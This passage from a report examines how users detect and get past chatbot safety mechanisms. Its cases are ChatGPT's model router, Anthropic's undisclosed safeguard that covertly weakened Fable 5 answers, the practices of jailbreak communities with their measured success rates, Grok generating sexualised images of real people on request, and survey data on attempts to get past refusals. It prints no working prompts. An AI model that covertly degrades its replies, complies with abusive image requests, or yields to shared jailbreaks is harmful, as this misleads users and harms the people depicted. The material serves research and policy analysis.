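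OpenAI had published the distress explanation more than three weeks before the discovery, so Lex was wrong to dismiss it as something the company came up with afterwards, although OpenAI may have since widened the router's purpose without saying so. The review suggests that the practice could be deceptive under consumer law, but a court would have to decide that, and a log of model names can't settle it. The log also doesn't show that the replies were worse, because Lex did not compare the quality of the two models' answers. OpenAI expected the replies to be more helpful, while many users found them patronising.

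Some claims were only partly supported. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that users had found what appeared to be a second special model, for prompts that might be asking for something illegal. The users had seen a model name, which is good evidence that the model existed. But they had to guess its purpose, and Turley's post mentioned only sensitive and emotional topics.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

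OpenAI kept the router, but at the start of October it updated GPT-5 Instant, its faster model, and began sending the sensitive parts of conversations there, as The Hans India's *OpenAI Routes Sensitive Chats to GPT-5 Instant for More Supportive Responses* reported. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to 3 October. The company worked on it with more than 170 mental health experts and says it reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. These figures measure how well the model handles distress, not how often the router mistakes ordinary conversation for distress, which was the users' complaint.

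By November ChatGPT was labelling at least some of the switches. OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about its new GPT-5.1 model, and within hours the thread had more than 1,200 comments, most of them sharply critical. The Decoder reports that people who had selected GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 were getting replies marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini". They said venting about work or describing a fight in a fantasy game could trigger the switch. Users could see from the label that a switch had occurred, but they still did not know what had triggered it and could not refuse it. Several asked OpenAI to let paying customers disable the router.

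In December OpenAI stopped sending sensitive queries to a reasoning model, partly on the grounds that its newer GPT-5.2 Instant could handle them, according to Gizmodo. As part of the same changes, it made its cheapest model the default for free users to save money. A user who noticed a change in ChatGPT's style that month could not have told from the style alone whether the reason was safety or cost. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, so the detailed theories about when the router would override a user's choice of that model no longer apply.

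### What people posted about GPT-4o

The campaign to save GPT-4o used the hashtag #keep4o. Wu's study, published in August 2026, collected 61,846 original posts with that hashtag on X between August 2025 and March 2026, leaving out replies and reposts. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. Wu developed a set of categories and used a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to apply them, then ran a second pass over categories where the model was likely to miss cases. The model classified 57,419 posts, leaving out those that were too unclear, and assigned each at most one main theme.

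Of these, 4,540 posts (7.91%) were mainly about what Wu calls "model configuration interventions". The category covers routing, safety mechanisms, system settings and other constraints on the model's behaviour. Posts about how OpenAI had responded and whether people could trust it (15.30%) were more common, as were posts about users' experiences with GPT-4o (14.89%). Another 22.79% fitted none of the eight themes.

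The 7.91% does not measure how many people encountered the router or how many posts mentioned it. Some posts in the category concern other changes, and a post that accused OpenAI of dishonesty about routing might have been categorized under trust instead, because each post could have only one theme. The accounts also averaged nearly ten posts each, so a few very active campaigners could have greatly affected the percentages.

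Among the 22,879 posts in the study that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, 36.73% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 29.25% cited users' rights or fair treatment. A post could count under two reasons. A better replacement model would not have answered the second group's objection, because they disputed the company's right to make the decision for them.

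Only 2.32% of the classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Wu infers that users were questioning whether anything could replace it rather than planning to switch. That fits the campaign's purpose, but people who had found a satisfactory alternative had less reason to keep posting under #keep4o.

### How companion-app users infer a stricter filter

Users of companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, had similar disputes before ChatGPT's router existed. In February 2023, the Replika app removed erotic roleplay after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority. Users described grief and betrayal, and forum moderators posted suicide prevention resources. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) recounts that the chief executive later acknowledged that users' companions had lost their personalities, and that the company began restoring the feature within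 weeks. The episode involved an older generation of chatbots, but users were right that their companions behaved differently because the company had changed something.

More often, nobody confirms the inference. In *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) studied Reddit posts from July 2017 to August 2025 in which people disclosed a romantic or sexual relationship with an AI companion. They used successive text filters to narrow 1.38 million posts to 3,383 that very probably described the writer's own relationship. Software grouped these posts by topic, and the researchers read samples to name and check the topics. They dropped one incoherent group, which left 3,292 posts.

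About a quarter of these (25.73%) concerned platform governance, meaning the companies' rules, filters and policy decisions. Only 6% were straightforwardly about a happy relationship. One writer asked, "Was the filter reinforced this month?", because the chatbot was now deleting scenes it had allowed the month before. Others blamed stricter censorship or a new model for shorter or shallower replies. Through such before-and-after comparisons, users can notice a large change, especially when many people report it at once, but they cannot tell a new filter from a new model that writes shorter replies.

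Some users looked for more evidence by asking whether the paid version still allowed what the free one no longer did, or by provoking their chatbots to find the limits and see whether these stayed the same. A few implied that human moderators were influencing the replies in real time. Chang and colleagues also found people making the opposite mistake of attributing a filter's effects to the companion itself. When a companion became sexually reserved, these users thought its personality had changed and did not consider that the company might have changed its policy.

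Users who thought a filter had tightened often asked for or recommended another app, usually for its looser moderation. Several had already left an app because they could not understand the changes or reach anyone at the company, though they did not give up AI companions. Switching services is also a workaround, and it requires no knowledge of how the first filter works, but it removes whatever protection that filter gave. A company that measures safety only on its own service would count a user's departure as one fewer risky conversation, even if the conversation continued elsewhere under weaker safeguards.

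The odds that a post concerned governance rose by about 36% a year, but this trend may partly reflect new apps with different rules, since the 2017 posts all came from a single Replika forum and the 2024 posts came from 15 forums. Five forums devoted to Replika and character.ai supplied 93.6% of the posts. The study cannot track anyone from a first suspicion to a decision to leave, because 90.63% of the writers appeared only once.

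Fabes's August 2026 study covered a wider range of companion apps, using 5,504 Reddit posts from eight communities. Three language models from different companies coded each post. Although the search terms favoured talk of love and attachment, only 45% of the posts were about the writer's relationship with their own chatbot. About 17% were about continuity, a category that combines changes in a chatbot's behaviour, memory problems and moves between apps. Of the continuity posts about the writer's own chatbot, 29% expressed positive emotion and 25% negative, so not everyone who writes about a change or a move is in distress.

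The study has no separate category for filters. It groups complaints about company policy with bugs and requests for advice under technical problems, so it cannot show how often people blamed a filter for a change. Fabes also left out two official company forums because they consisted largely of announcements and moderated support threads. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of personal relationships, but people may well take complaints about a filter to those forums.

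### Who does not appear on the forums

These studies cannot show how common such experiences are among ordinary users, because people seldom post about conversations that go as usual. Fabes notes that Reddit's users are younger, more often male and more technically minded than the general population. The Decoder makes a similar point about the GPT-5.1 thread, noting that most ChatGPT users never explore the different models and many do not know how they differ. Users who never chose a model are unlikely to notice when a different one answers.

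Forum posts also seldom include enough evidence to check their claims. In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, an undated post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user says ChatGPT silently switched to GPT-5 but still displayed "GPT-4o". The post gives no technical data, so a reader cannot tell whether the display was wrong or GPT-4o had answered in an unfamiliar way. Someone replied that the ChatGPT team did not monitor that forum.

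Estimating how often a filter acts and how often it is wrong requires a count of all messages, including the uneventful ones, and usually only the company has that count.

### Claude Fable 5 and its two kinds of safeguard

Anthropic published some of these figures when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's outputs to train a competitor. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, would answer the requests they flagged. Anthropic's launch post said that the switch to Opus 4.8 happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and that users would be told every time. It also said that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests because Anthropic had deliberately made them cautious.

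The 319-page system card, which sets out safety disclosures, also described a different kind of safeguard for work on building frontier language models, such as designing the hardware and software to train them. In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic said that this safeguard would be invisible to users and that no other model would take over. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. The methods included altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity and adding small trained changes to the model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

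The check that exposed ChatGPT's router would have failed here, because the name of the answering model would have stayed the same. The press report *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) wrongly described the safeguard as a silent switch to a less capable model, which the system card had expressly ruled out.

People learned about this safeguard from Anthropic's disclosure, not from noticing bad answers. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with its maker's goals. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself, arguing that if Anthropic wanted to slow the race towards self-improving AI, it should stop using its own best model for that work and let everyone else use it.

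Secrecy also gives unaffected users a reason to doubt their answers. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic weakens 3 in every 10,000 answers, in line with its estimate, and that 2% of the rest are poor for ordinary reasons. About 200 poor answers would then be unrelated to the safeguard, but the people who received them could not rule it out. An engineer who builds training systems for large models would have more reason to suspect it, because the affected traffic was concentrated among a few organisations.

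Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go openly to Opus 4.8, and developers whose software connects to the model would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic explained, in a passage Willison (2026) reproduces, that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust enough takes time. It said an invisible one could be narrower, which allowed a quick release with very few false positives.

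This argument is serious, since groups that trade jailbreaks can learn something from every visible block, but hiding the safeguard also makes its errors harder to find. Anthropic asks users to report mistaken blocks and says the reports help it narrow its filters. Users can't report a block they don't know about, so the company would have had to rely mostly on its own estimate of how few false positives there were. Willison welcomed the reversal but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction entirely, and Howard's objection applies equally to visible restrictions.

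Users of Fable 5 now get much more information than ChatGPT's users had in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users see a notice when the model switches, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with the substitute model unless the user switches back. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the request or choose another model.

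Users may still have to guess what caused the block. The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A user who keeps rewording a question may be changing the wrong text, because the classifier may have reacted to a sentence in an attached document. If the user switches back to Fable 5 while the original request is still in the conversation, the safeguard may act again. The user could easily conclude that Anthropic had marked their account as suspicious, when the old message alone would explain the second block.

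Users who thought Fable 5 blocked all biology questions would have been nearly right at first. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Anthropic intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, accepting many false positives so that it could release the model sooner for other work. On 7 August, the company announced a retrained classifier that reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in its own tests. The new classifier still blocked subjects such as virology and drug development, but it let through far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. A student who had learned in June not to ask Fable 5 about biology would by then have been avoiding many questions it could answer.

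## How jailbreak communities share and keep what they learn

When a chatbot refuses a request, the user can reword it or look up wording that has worked for somebody else. Soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, people began posting screenshots of jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit. Some went on to collect prompts, rate them and update them when they stopped working. They get quicker feedback than creators who trade coded spellings, because the model's reply shows whether a prompt worked.

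### The first public jailbreakers

In *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 practitioners in December 2022 and January 2023, when their activity had no settled name. They started with the people most active in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. The participants included software engineers, academics, an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Nearly all were men, partly because only four of the twelve non-male practitioners they approached agreed to an interview.

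The participants' main motives were curiosity and fun. They liked finding a model's limits, and some also hoped to reduce harm by exposing weaknesses. The researchers call the activity "red teaming", a term from military exercises and computer security for attacking your own side's defences to improve them. Only four participants used that term. Six said "prompt engineering", and others preferred names such as "alchemy", "scrying" or "spellcasting".

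Inie and colleagues describe red teaming as non-malicious, but that is partly because they define it that way. They studied people who shared their work openly, and they acknowledge that interviewees were unlikely to confess to a crime. Their study is good evidence that many early public jailbreakers meant no harm, but it doesn't cover people who kept their prompts to themselves. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports that, among the ordinary users surveyed, wanting information a chatbot had refused to give was about as common a motive for jailbreaking as entertainment or curiosity.

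The participants had a strong norm of giving credit. One, who had collected examples in a blog post, worried that the interviewers would think the ideas were original, and pointed out that readers could see where each example came from. Credit gives people a reason to publish what they find. It also lets later readers trace a prompt to its inventor and ask whether it still works.

Much of what the participants knew was craft knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to explain. One participant said the work felt like "hacking at something with a machete". After the first interview, the researchers asked people to demonstrate on a live model, because concrete examples were more useful than general questions. From the interviews, they listed 12 strategies and 35 techniques. A newcomer could use such a list to decide what to try next without necessarily understanding why any of it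 works.

Participants expressed their folk theories through metaphors. Most commonly, they described the model as a fortress, with walls to get around or a guard to get past. Others said that morality had been "baked into" the model. The guard metaphor suggests a separate filter that checks messages, while "baked into" suggests the model's own training. Like people who hold the valve theory of the thermostat, jailbreakers with the wrong picture could still find wording that worked.

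Inie and colleagues also describe a study of 92 people by Yu and colleagues. Participants with no special training managed to jailbreak models, though those who rated their knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to succeed more often.

### A year of shared prompts

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts between December 2022 and December 2023, of which 1,405 (about 9%) were jailbreaks. They used 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat service Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. The findings are old, but nobody seems to have mapped jailbreak communities as thoroughly since.

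The researchers mostly relied on users' own labels to decide which prompts were jailbreaks. As a check, three people independently classified a sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and they agreed almost perfectly. The labels are therefore a good guide to what a prompt was for, but not to whether it worked.

Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 posted only one. Twenty-eight accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days and posted nine each on average. The busiest account shared 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days, and soon adapted its prompts from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Most members of these groups probably posted no prompts. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members, but the researchers could extract jailbreaks from only 183 accounts, or 1.4%.

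Shen and colleagues also report 131 "jailbreak communities", which are groups of similar prompts, not people. To find them, the researchers counted the single-character changes needed to turn each jailbreak into every other one. They converted each count into a similarity score and linked any two prompts that scored above 0.5. They then used a standard algorithm to find clusters of prompts with many links to one another and few to the rest.

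If someone copies a 500-character prompt and changes 50 of the characters, the two versions are still about 90% alike and will probably end up in the same cluster. If someone else keeps the idea but rewrites every sentence, the result will look unrelated. The clusters therefore show how people copy and revise texts, but not how they pass on ideas in their own words.

About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine jailbreak prompts. These small clusters came from two accounts and lasted 42 days on average, while the 11 largest averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. The researchers suggest that people spread prompts that work and write variants of them, while the others soon disappear. That must explain part of the difference, but probably only a small part, because in their tests on GPT-3.5, prompts from the large clusters succeeded 69% of the time and a sample from the smaller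 ones succeeded 64% of the time. An early start or one persistent maintainer may have mattered as much as how well the prompts worked.

Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. From September 2023, the websites supplied more than three-quarters of the jailbreaks in the data. Some of their users had begun to package a jailbreak with a model, so that visitors could start chatting without having to work out how the filter worked or copy a prompt.

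The shift to websites may look larger than it was, because the researchers could see only part of Discord. They searched a public directory of servers for "ChatGPT" and inspected the 20 largest results, which left out small or unlisted servers and all private messages. Three of the six servers they chose produced no prompts after September 2023. Their members may have stopped sharing prompts or moved somewhere the researchers had not joined.

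On Discord, the researchers found posters asking others not to share certain prompts on public platforms, so that nobody would detect them. One cluster of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The data would not include prompts that never left a private group.

### How a community knows what works

Jailbreak prompts can stop working, so JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, let users vote on them. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) explains that anyone could submit a prompt, which the site posted after a brief check. Logged-in users voted prompts up if they worked and down if they didn't, and the site listed those with the highest net vote first.

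Users could change their votes at any time, which would let the ranking keep up with changes to the models. But someone who has moved on to a newer prompt has little reason to go back and vote against the old one. Suppose a prompt has a net vote of 900 when the company blocks it, and a prompt that still works has 100. The blocked prompt will stay higher on the list until votes close the 800-point gap.

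Forums depended more on comments. Shen and colleagues found that people commenting on a jailbreak often discussed whether it worked. Comments are dated, so a newcomer might see that a prompt people praised in March was failing by June.

In both systems, as among creators who disguise words, people rarely try the plain version for comparison. Shen and colleagues did, using 390 questions that they had GPT-4 generate and then reviewed by hand. The questions covered 13 categories that OpenAI's rules did not allow, including fraud and malware but also legal and financial advice. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of them with no jailbreak. For political lobbying, it answered 97% of the plain questions and only 90% when the researchers added jailbreaks. In one case, it wrote campaign emails when asked plainly but declined when the jailbreak gave it an unsuitable character to play. Someone who always used a jailbreak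 for such requests would have credited it with answers that GPT-3.5 also gave without one.

The jailbreaks had a large effect on more dangerous subjects. For example, GPT-3.5 answered 5% of plain questions about illegal activity and 52% of those with a jailbreak.

These success rates all concern models from 2023, and they fell sharply within that year. Jailbreaks from the large clusters succeeded 67% of the time on the June version of GPT-3.5 but only 10% of the time on the November version, although the model answered plain questions about as often as before. The researchers then put harmless questions, such as a simple sum, inside jailbreaks that no longer worked, and the model refused those too. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added an unannounced safeguard against the jailbreaks themselves. Rewording raised the success rate of the best prompt from 48% to as much as 86%, so the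 safeguard seems to have relied heavily on familiar wording.

In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) tested nine commercial models with 198 prompts that people had posted in online communities between January and May 2025. The success rate was between 1.3% and 2.8%, depending on which platform the prompts came from. The two studies used different prompts, questions and scoring, so we can't compare the figures exactly, but a fall from around two-thirds to under 3% suggests that copying a jailbreak from a forum had become far less reliable. Companies have since added further safeguards, such as the separate classifiers on Claude Fable 5.

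A collection of prompts can be useful even if each one rarely works, because people can keep trying. If each of 50 different prompts had an independent 2% chance of working, someone who tried them all would have a 64% chance of at least one success. Gasmi and colleagues also found that prompts which worked on one model often failed on another. To stay useful, a community therefore has to keep separate notes for each model and revise them after every update.

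### Reddit removes a forum

By December 2025, r/ChatGPTJailbreak had grown to more than 229,000 members, about 17 times its size two years earlier. Reddit banned it on 18 December, the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025) reported the same day. One person who drew attention to the ban said the community had received no warning.

Visitors to the forum found a notice saying that it had broken Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit. The notice did not explain how members had interfered, and some speculated that Reddit was worried about prompts that might affect its deals to supply data to companies such as OpenAI. That is possible, but a Rule 8 violation fits many other explanations.

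Members were soon gathering on Discord, and some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, where no single company can delete them. PiunikaWeb's report, written within hours of the ban, does not say how many people moved. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) lists four earlier bans, between 2015 and 2020, that sent Reddit users to Voat, a rival site. When Reddit banned a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory in September 2018, Voat had its largest day of new registrations since 2015. But across six general-interest subjects, such as gaming and technology, Reddit had 158 times as much activity as Voat.

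Those bans concerned harassment, conspiracy theories and politics, and jailbreakers may have found it easier to move because many already used Discord. Even so, a banned community probably loses its casual readers, who came across the forum while using Reddit for something else. Newcomers also lose access to years of comments about which prompts had stopped working. The most committed members are likely to find one another again, but where researchers and AI companies see less of what they do. As with Instagram's blocked hashtags, the people who remain may look more active and more extreme even if there are fewer of them.

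GitHub, where programmers store and share files, had also been removing collections of jailbreaks. X announced terms, effective 15 January 2026, that forbade jailbreaking and "prompt engineering" intended to override safety controls, and said it could close the accounts of people who broke them. As PiunikaWeb describes the clause, a researcher who tests a safeguard to report its faults could violate the clause as easily as someone who means harm.

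### Sexual images of real people

Some groups share workarounds to hurt people outside the group. Users of the messaging app Telegram have traded ways to get image generators to make sexual pictures of real people. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* quotes 404 Media's reporting on one such group, which targeted Grok, the chatbot built into X. Indicator, a publication about online deception, links these exchanges to a wave of abuse that began in late December 2025.

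During that wave, X users publicly asked Grok to undress people in photographs. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh analysed 24 hours of the images Grok posted and counted about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or removed clothing. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) puts the total at at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

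The users whom Conger and colleagues describe asked Grok directly for what they wanted, and it complied, so jailbreak groups shouldn't be blamed for most of these images. 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) adds that abuse of this kind had gone on at X for years. Shared workarounds matter more when a filter refuses the plain request. They may have contributed to the sexual videos WIRED found on Grok's separate app and website, which were far more explicit than anything Grok had posted on X, but it isn't clear from the videos what their makers had typed.

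The victims took no part in these communities. After an ICE agent killed Renée Good in Minneapolis, Grok altered a picture of her body to put her in a bikini. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) reports that the foundation's researchers saw users of a hidden forum share criminal images of children and say that Grok had made them. In March 2026, a group of teenagers in Tennessee sued xAI, Grok's developer. They allege that people used xAI's tools to make nude images of them, which then spread on social media and which people traded in chatrooms.

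xAI first responded in early January by limiting photo editing to paying users. Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI* dates the change to about ten days after the feature's launch, following a public outcry and government investigations. Charging for a tool reduces the number of users and makes them easier to trace, but it does not change what a subscriber can make. xAI also publicly pledged to deal with the problem. Months later, WIRED looked through hundreds of public Grok links and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of people who had not consented, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

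In July 2026, the security company Mindgard found that a jailbreak which had produced graphic sexual and violent images in ChatGPT also worked on Grok. The prompt was simple and never explicitly asked for such content, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Gasmi and colleagues had found that jailbreaks seldom carried over from one model to another, but when one does, a group that discovers it can use it on several companies' services.

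### Whether open sharing helps defenders

People who publish jailbreaks often argue that companies can't fix weaknesses they don't know about, and there is some evidence for this. Inie and colleagues report that online collections by a few prolific jailbreakers became a resource for model developers, who badly needed testers at the time. Gasmi and colleagues say that online communities often find weaknesses weeks or months before formal safety assessments do. Defenders also need a steady supply of new examples, because detectors go out of date as jailbreaks change. The Discord users who asked others to keep prompts off public platforms evidently also believed that publicity helps the companies.

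It is less clear how much the companies depend on published jailbreaks. OpenAI's safeguard of November 2023 blocked many jailbreaks that had circulated publicly, but the company could also have found them in its own records of what people typed to ChatGPT. Outsiders have no such records, so published jailbreaks are one of the few ways they can check a company's safety claims.

Ordinary users may also benefit from shared jailbreaks. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) argues that people can use them to expose automated accounts that pose as humans on social media, which is possible only if the methods are widely known. If a chatbot keeps refusing a harmless question, the user may also need a rewording that someone else has posted.

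The case against open sharing is that it helps people who could not have found a jailbreak themselves, and that companies may be slow to respond. Among the five most effective prompts that Shen and colleagues tested, the earliest had been online for more than 240 days. The researchers reported their findings to five organisations, but only one had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted their paper. Criminals read the same channels as hobbyists. The research company Open Measures found jailbreakers and other attackers mainly on 4chan, Discord and Telegram, according to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*.

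Whether to publish a jailbreak depends on what it produces and how soon the company can block it. Publishing a prompt that produces a rude joke does little damage and may teach people something about the model. But a prompt that produces sexual images of real people can harm more people each day until it is blocked, and the company could learn just as much from a private report. It makes sense to tell the company first and publish the exact wording only once it no longer works. If the company ignores the report, researchers can put pressure on it by announcing that the weakness exists, without releasing the prompt.

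None of these studies measured how much harm came from prompts that people had found in public. Estimating it would require counting the harmful outputs that came from shared jailbreaks, private ones and plain requests. The companies could work out much of this by searching their logs for prompts that had already appeared on forums.

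## Surveys of how common the beliefs and workarounds are

Most people who try to get past a chatbot's refusal probably never join a jailbreak forum. The fullest evidence on how many people try comes from Grosse and Ebert's *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. In June and July 2024, they screened 3,270 British adults through Prolific, a company that pays people to join online studies. The group closely matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, and 1,166 (36%) used a chatbot at least once a week. These weekly users could take a longer survey, which produced 906 responses after the researchers dropped careless and hurried ones. Nearly all of the 906 respondents used ChatGPT.

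### Attempts to get past a refusal

Grosse and Ebert asked people whether a chatbot had ever "intentionally refused an answer or a task". Of the 834 who answered, 483 had never been refused, 186 had been refused once and 165 several times. When the 351 who had been refused were asked whether they had ever tried to make the chatbot produce what it had refused, 231 said they had, about half of them more than once.

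Those 231 people are 28% of the 834 who answered the first question and 25% of all 906. The paper uses both figures, which differ because 72 people had no reported answer. Leaving them out gives 28% and treats them as if they resembled everyone else, while counting them as people who never tried gives 25%. A third percentage is more informative about behaviour. Of the people who had met a refusal, 66% tried to get past one, so trying again was the usual response.

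If these weekly users are typical, about 9% of British adults, or roughly five million people, had tried to get past a refusal by mid-2024. This estimate excludes anyone who used chatbots less often. The forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 229,000 members worldwide when Reddit banned it, so nearly all of the five million could not have been members.

Grosse and Ebert counted any attempt to overcome a chatbot's built-in limits, whatever its purpose, so these figures do not measure malicious use. One respondent knew that the chatbot "had interpreted my input incorrectly and I was doing nothing wrong". Another was writing a book with a gory scene. The researchers suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most cases better than "jailbreaking".

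The three motives the survey offered were almost equally common. Of the 231 people, who could choose more than one, 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's abilities and limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120, about half, wanted specific information. (The paper's figure of 191 people with a single motive conflicts with its other totals, which allow for only 126.) The survey did not ask what information people wanted. A company would most want to know about the people seeking information, because they include both those a filter wrongly refused and those it was meant to stop.

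Men were about twice as likely as women to have tried a workaround: 168 of the 520 men (32%) and 60 of the 380 women (16%) had done so. The researchers asked about attempts only if a person had met a refusal, so men may have met more refusals. That is plausible, since many more men than women used chatbots in their free time out of curiosity or for entertainment. People who rated their own chatbot skills highly also tried more often. But when the researchers put such traits into one regression, none of them reliably predicted who had tried, which is hard to reconcile with a twofold difference between men and women.

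The survey also misses some workarounds. A chatbot user who avoided all refusals by wording every request carefully would have answered "never" to the first question and would not have seen the second. The survey may also have counted some ordinary faults as refusals, since 47 people said they had recognised a refusal because the chatbot gave an error.

These results describe the chatbots of mid-2024, before ChatGPT's safety router and Claude Fable 5. A survey today that asked only about refusals would miss people who got an answer from a substitute model.

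### Removal and suspected suppression on TikTok

Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, surveyed people in Britain who had posted on TikTok at least once. They recruited through Prolific in 2023 and 2024 and kept the 627 people who passed all three attention checks. They had recruited extra LGBTQ+ respondents, so they weighted the overall results to restore the original balance.

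Of the respondents, 12.8% said TikTok had removed something they posted, and 14.1% believed it had suppressed something. About half of each group reported both, so roughly one in five respondents reported at least one. Suspicion of suppression is not just a reaction to having lost a post, since about half of those who suspected it reported no removal.

The second percentage is less reliable than the first. The questionnaire gave a video with very few views as an example of what a user might take for suppression, and nearly everyone who posts has had one. The researchers also warn that their use of the word "censorship" may have influenced the answers.

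The difference between reported removals and suspected suppression was clearest when respondents were grouped by ethnicity. Among white respondents, 12.3% reported a removal and 12.5% suspected suppression. Among the 111 respondents who were Asian, Black or of multiple ethnicities, 17 (15%) reported a removal and 25 (23%) suspected suppression. Ungless and colleagues suggest that these users may be more suspicious without being suppressed more often, or that TikTok may prefer to suppress their posts because removals are easier to prove and cause scandals. A survey cannot show which explanation is right, and the size of the gap is uncertain because only 25 people in this group suspected suppression.

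Disabled respondents reported more removals and more suppression than others, even after the researchers controlled for the fact that they posted more on controversial topics. Bisexual respondents were more likely to report removals (22%) than straight (11.5%) or gay respondents (4.5%), but the figure for gay respondents represents two people out of 44.

Marginalised users were not always more likely to report a removal. In the researchers' statistical model, straight men were about as likely to report one as women and nonbinary people who were not straight, and more likely than straight women. This is partly because more men said they had posted content that some may find offensive (about 30%, compared with 12% of women), which accounted for men's higher rate of having such posts removed.

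People's beliefs about what TikTok censors did not closely match their own experience. Nonbinary respondents agreed more strongly than men that TikTok's algorithm censors posts about social justice, although no nonbinary respondent reported losing such a post. They may have picked up this belief from other people, as many participants in the interview studies did, or from noticing which subjects seldom appeared in their feeds. When asked why TikTok removes posts that follow its guidelines, respondents agreed most strongly that other users had reported the posts.

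### Who loses posts, and which posts

*Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) reports an American survey of 909 adults about removals on any platform. 29% said that a site had taken down their content in the past year "for reasons you disagreed with", and 12% said the same of an account.

The researchers deliberately recruited extra transgender people, LGBTQ people, people from racial minorities and conservatives, and some of these groups reported more removals than others. The survey's figures are therefore not estimates for the American public, but they are useful for comparing groups. Among transgender respondents, 46% had lost content, compared with 26% of cisgender respondents. Among conservatives, 34% had lost content, compared with 25% of moderates. Black and white respondents did not differ clearly on lost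 content, but more Black respondents had lost an account (16% compared with 10%).

Haimson and colleagues then analysed longer answers from 207 people who were conservative, transgender or Black, some of whom they had recruited separately. Political content was the most common kind of removed post in all three groups, reported by 21% to 24% of people in each. The groups differed in what else was removed. Of the 70 conservatives, 14 described removed posts that the researchers classified as clearly false, and 13 had posts about Covid-19 removed. Of the 66 transgender participants, 14 had posts removed as "adult" even though the posts seemed to follow the site's rules. One said a site had flagged videos of their cats napping and playing with feathers as inappropriate sexual content. Of the 100 Black participants, 11 had posts about racism or racial justice removed.

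The researchers conclude that conservatives mostly lost posts that broke the rules, while transgender and Black users often lost posts that followed them or fell into a grey area. If so, groups with similar removal rates can have very different error rates. However, the researchers never saw the posts. They compared participants' descriptions with the sites' guidelines, and people may describe their own posts charitably. The researchers also state that they are all politically liberal, which matters when they judge from a sentence or two whether a conservative's post was misinformation. Many of the cases require this kind of judgement, though the cat videos do not.

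The question's wording also affects the percentages. Someone whose post was removed but who accepted the decision should have answered no. So if one group is quicker to dispute removals than another, it will report more of them even if the platforms treat both alike.

Neither this survey nor the TikTok one could check reported removals against a platform's records. In the TikTok survey, six of the straight respondents said they had lost offensive posts but also said they had never posted any. They may have meant that TikTok wrongly called the posts offensive, or they may have read the two questions differently. Platforms' own reports don't show how many users have lost posts, because they count posts, not people. Ungless and colleagues cite TikTok's figure of more than 100 million automated removals every quarter, which could come from many users losing one video each or from far fewer spammers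 losing thousands each. Researchers could get a better-verified figure by asking respondents for the removal notices they received.

### How many people think they have been shadowbanned

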